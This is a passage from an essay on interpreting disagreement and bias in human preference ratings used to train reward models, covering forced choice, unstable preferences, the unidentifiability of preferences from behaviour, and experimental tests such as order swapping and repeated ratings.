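Some departures from the pool are plainly mistakes. A rater who prefers an answer with a wrong drug dose because they missed the error would presumably want the developer to disregard that choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) formalises this by separating the options a rater would stably endorse from those the rater marks, and linking the two with a table of error probabilities.

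In the same framework, some variation comes from raters who find both responses acceptable but must pick one, so they choose arbitrarily. This variation is neither error nor preference. Suppose 30% of raters accept only y, 10% accept only y′, and 60% accept both and pick at random. Then y gets 60% of the votes. The raters who accept both have p = 0.5 and a residual of −0.1, which looks like a mild dislike of y even though they have no such dislike and have made no mistake.

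In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice. They showed 20 Malaysian participants prompts about local issues, with three responses each, and let them accept as many responses as they liked. Three people judged each prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more people, so keeping only one winner would have discarded an answer that most of the panel accepted. Chua and colleagues argue that such disagreement often reflects different but legitimate points of view. In their example, one person may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

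The 85 prompts are good evidence against forcing a single winner, but they only weakly support the claim that participants held distinct viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each verdict had independently had that chance of approval, a majority would have approved two or more responses on about 80% of prompts, close to the observed 79%. The evidence for distinct viewpoints has to come from the participants' written reasons, which Chua and colleagues also collected.

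Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, goes further, arguing that developers should stop averaging people's preferences. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, a model trained on the average will suit the majority and keep failing the rest. On this view, most of b is information about what someone needs, and calling it bias encourages developers to remove it. Gârbacea reports that personalised models beat others by 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use a person's history. This suggests that people have lasting tastes worth learning, though it doesn't show how much of the residual in comparison data they account for. Gârbacea would keep some safety rules the same for everyone to limit flattery and manipulation.

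Personalisation helps only if people have stable preferences to learn, and Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do. They cite a 1964 survey study in which people asked the same political question months apart gave answers that were barely related. In such cases people seem to make up an answer from whatever comes to mind. One rater in the PRISM data gave the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. In PluriHarms, people rated pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, and in 16.7% of cases the two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technical request to raise the reactor's power output while suppressing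 automatic shutdown.

Another explanation for the reactor ratings is that a layperson might not realise the technical wording describes something dangerous, so the rating would reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues' labels also depend on judgment. Besides the 25 "non-attitudes" in PRISM mentioned earlier, they counted 14 preferences constructed on the spot, four cases of careless or confused rating and one genuine but unsettled view. They distinguish "no opinion" from "constructed" by whether the content gives people anything to have an opinion about. This definition largely explains their finding that inconsistent scores for greetings and other generic content all reflected a lack of opinion.

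One reply is that an unstable preference is still useful. Someone who picks y in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a model can use that figure. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this where the contexts bring out considerations that matter, but not where the choice depends on wording or display order, or where the person has no view. They also grant that most people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Wu's experiment with swapped choices gives some support for that. Some participants who did not report a swap gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, so the original preference still had some effect.

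Finally, some of what researchers measure as b is the reward model's error. They can't observe g directly, so they measure the residual from a model's prediction. If the model predicts 0.7 for the pair in the running example, the two kinds of rater appear to have residuals of +0.1 and −0.3 instead of +0.2 and −0.2. The average of these two residuals, −0.1, is the model's error. A better text model could remove this error, but not the 0.4 difference between the two kinds of rater.

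### Why behaviour alone can't identify mistakes

We can call a choice a mistake only if we know what the person wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observing behaviour is not enough to learn this. The paper describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

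Suppose a rater picks y over y′ 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this rater values y more by 1.386. A rater who values y′ more by 1.386 but reliably leans towards the worse response would produce the same votes, as would one who values them equally but has a logit-scale bias of 1.386 towards y.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out these alternatives, even though they sound contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person values nothing and just behaves as observed. In another, the person values exactly what they do at every moment and is perfectly rational. In a talk about the result, Armstrong described full rationality as typical of the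 simplest explanations of human behaviour. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its opposite.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a sensible account of human values must be more complicated than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that a full account of people's biases needs a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might well contain the person's values, much as the shortest description of the planets' movements contains the law of gravity. Even then, the version with both signs reversed would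 remain, so a further assumption is needed.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as rational or worth wanting. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues consider three in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). People might plan in the same way across similar tasks, they might come close to achieving their goals, or researchers might already know people's goals in some tasks. The first assumption is not enough by itself, because a person who always does the reverse of what they want also plans consistently. Either of the other two rules out that case.

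For preference data, pairs like the terse and elaborate versions of the same content described earlier can play this role, because the developer decides in advance that padding is worth nothing. Suppose raters pick the padded version 62% of the time, so padding adds about 0.5 to the log-odds. On an ordinary pair, a similarly padded answer beats a short one 60% of the time, which is log-odds of about 0.4. Subtracting 0.5 leaves −0.1, so the short answer was slightly better. This correction assumes that padding affects raters equally in both cases, which the developer can't check from the votes on the ordinary pair.

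Such methods have had mixed results. Shah and colleagues simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and trained a neural network to learn how the agents planned. This recovered the agents' goals better than assuming the wrong bias did, but the network's inaccuracy outweighed the gain, which is a limitation of the network they used and not of the assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) instead specified the possible biases in advance and estimated them together with preferences and false beliefs. Several explanations often fitted the same few actions, and the method could then estimate how plausible each explanation was.

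*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that people's departures from rationality carry information about what they want, provided the model of their irrationality is correct. For example, the noise in a rater's comparisons partly reveals how strongly they prefer one response, as explained earlier. A developer who removed every such departure as "bias" would lose that information.

### Tests that favour one reading over another

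Experiments can still make some interpretations of b more plausible than others, given modest assumptions about what people want. The table shows what each interpretation predicts.

| If b mostly reflects | Same rater asked again | Order swapped | Time to check facts | Rater's other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | May or may not repeat | May follow position | Raters move towards the correct answer | Depend on knowledge and care |
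| Legitimate differences | Repeats if the purpose is the same | Same response wins | Disagreement remains | Fit the same taste |
| Answers made up on the spot | Often changes | May follow position | Changes without agreement | Show little pattern |

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices when asked again after three days, so the researchers tested models only on pairs that people had called "much better" one way or the other. This gives cleaner data but may discard mild preferences that are real. A rater who picks one response with probability 0.6 has such a preference but would repeat a choice only 52% of the time. A changed answer can also be legitimate if the person now wants the response for something else, so researchers should record the purpose each time.

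Repeating the question won't detect raters who consistently read "helpful" in different ways, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other checks. One is to interview raters about how they understood the question. Another is to test for differential item functioning, where two groups answer a question differently even though their members match on related questions.

If each rater sees a pair in both orders, some will pick whichever response comes first both times, and others will pick whichever comes second. Without an order effect, these two outcomes are equally common. In an earlier example, y won 70% of the time when it came first and 45% when it came second. If the two choices are independent, 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of raters would pick the first response both times, and 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% would pick the second both times. The 25-point gap is the effect of position, which hardly anyone would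 defend as a preference about the answers. Raters who pick the same response in both orders may have a real preference, although some will do so by chance.

Researchers could give raters time to check facts in reference works, or ask them again after they have acted on an answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a judgment made during the conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. For example, someone might prefer a confident travel plan until it makes them miss a train. Any such test needs a comparison group that judges again without new information, because people change many of their answers anyway. If 32% of answers change without new facts and 35% change with them, the facts made little difference. The direction of the changes also matters, because if people converge on an answer that a reference work supports, their earlier disagreement was probably a mistake.

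Repeated ratings can help show whether part of the residual is a stable trait of the rater. In *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair, 2026), ten language models each rated more than 100,000 words five times on qualities such as how strongly a word relates to each of the senses. Because every model rated every word repeatedly, the analysis could separate a word's average rating, a model's general habit of rating high or low, its lasting reactions to particular words, and noise. The models did have lasting reactions of their own. In preference data, the corresponding parts would be g, a general habit such as picking the first response, a rater's lasting taste, and choice noise together with passing moods. The design is expensive to run with people, since 50 raters judging 100 pairs twice must give 10,000 labels.

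A stable difference in preferences can still come from a lasting gap in knowledge. Suppose doctors consistently prefer a technical answer and laypeople consistently prefer a plain one. Researchers could give the laypeople a glossary and have them judge again. If they now choose the technical answer, they had rejected it because they couldn't follow it. If they still choose the plain one, they and the doctors probably want different things from an answer, and "bias" would be the wrong word for that difference.
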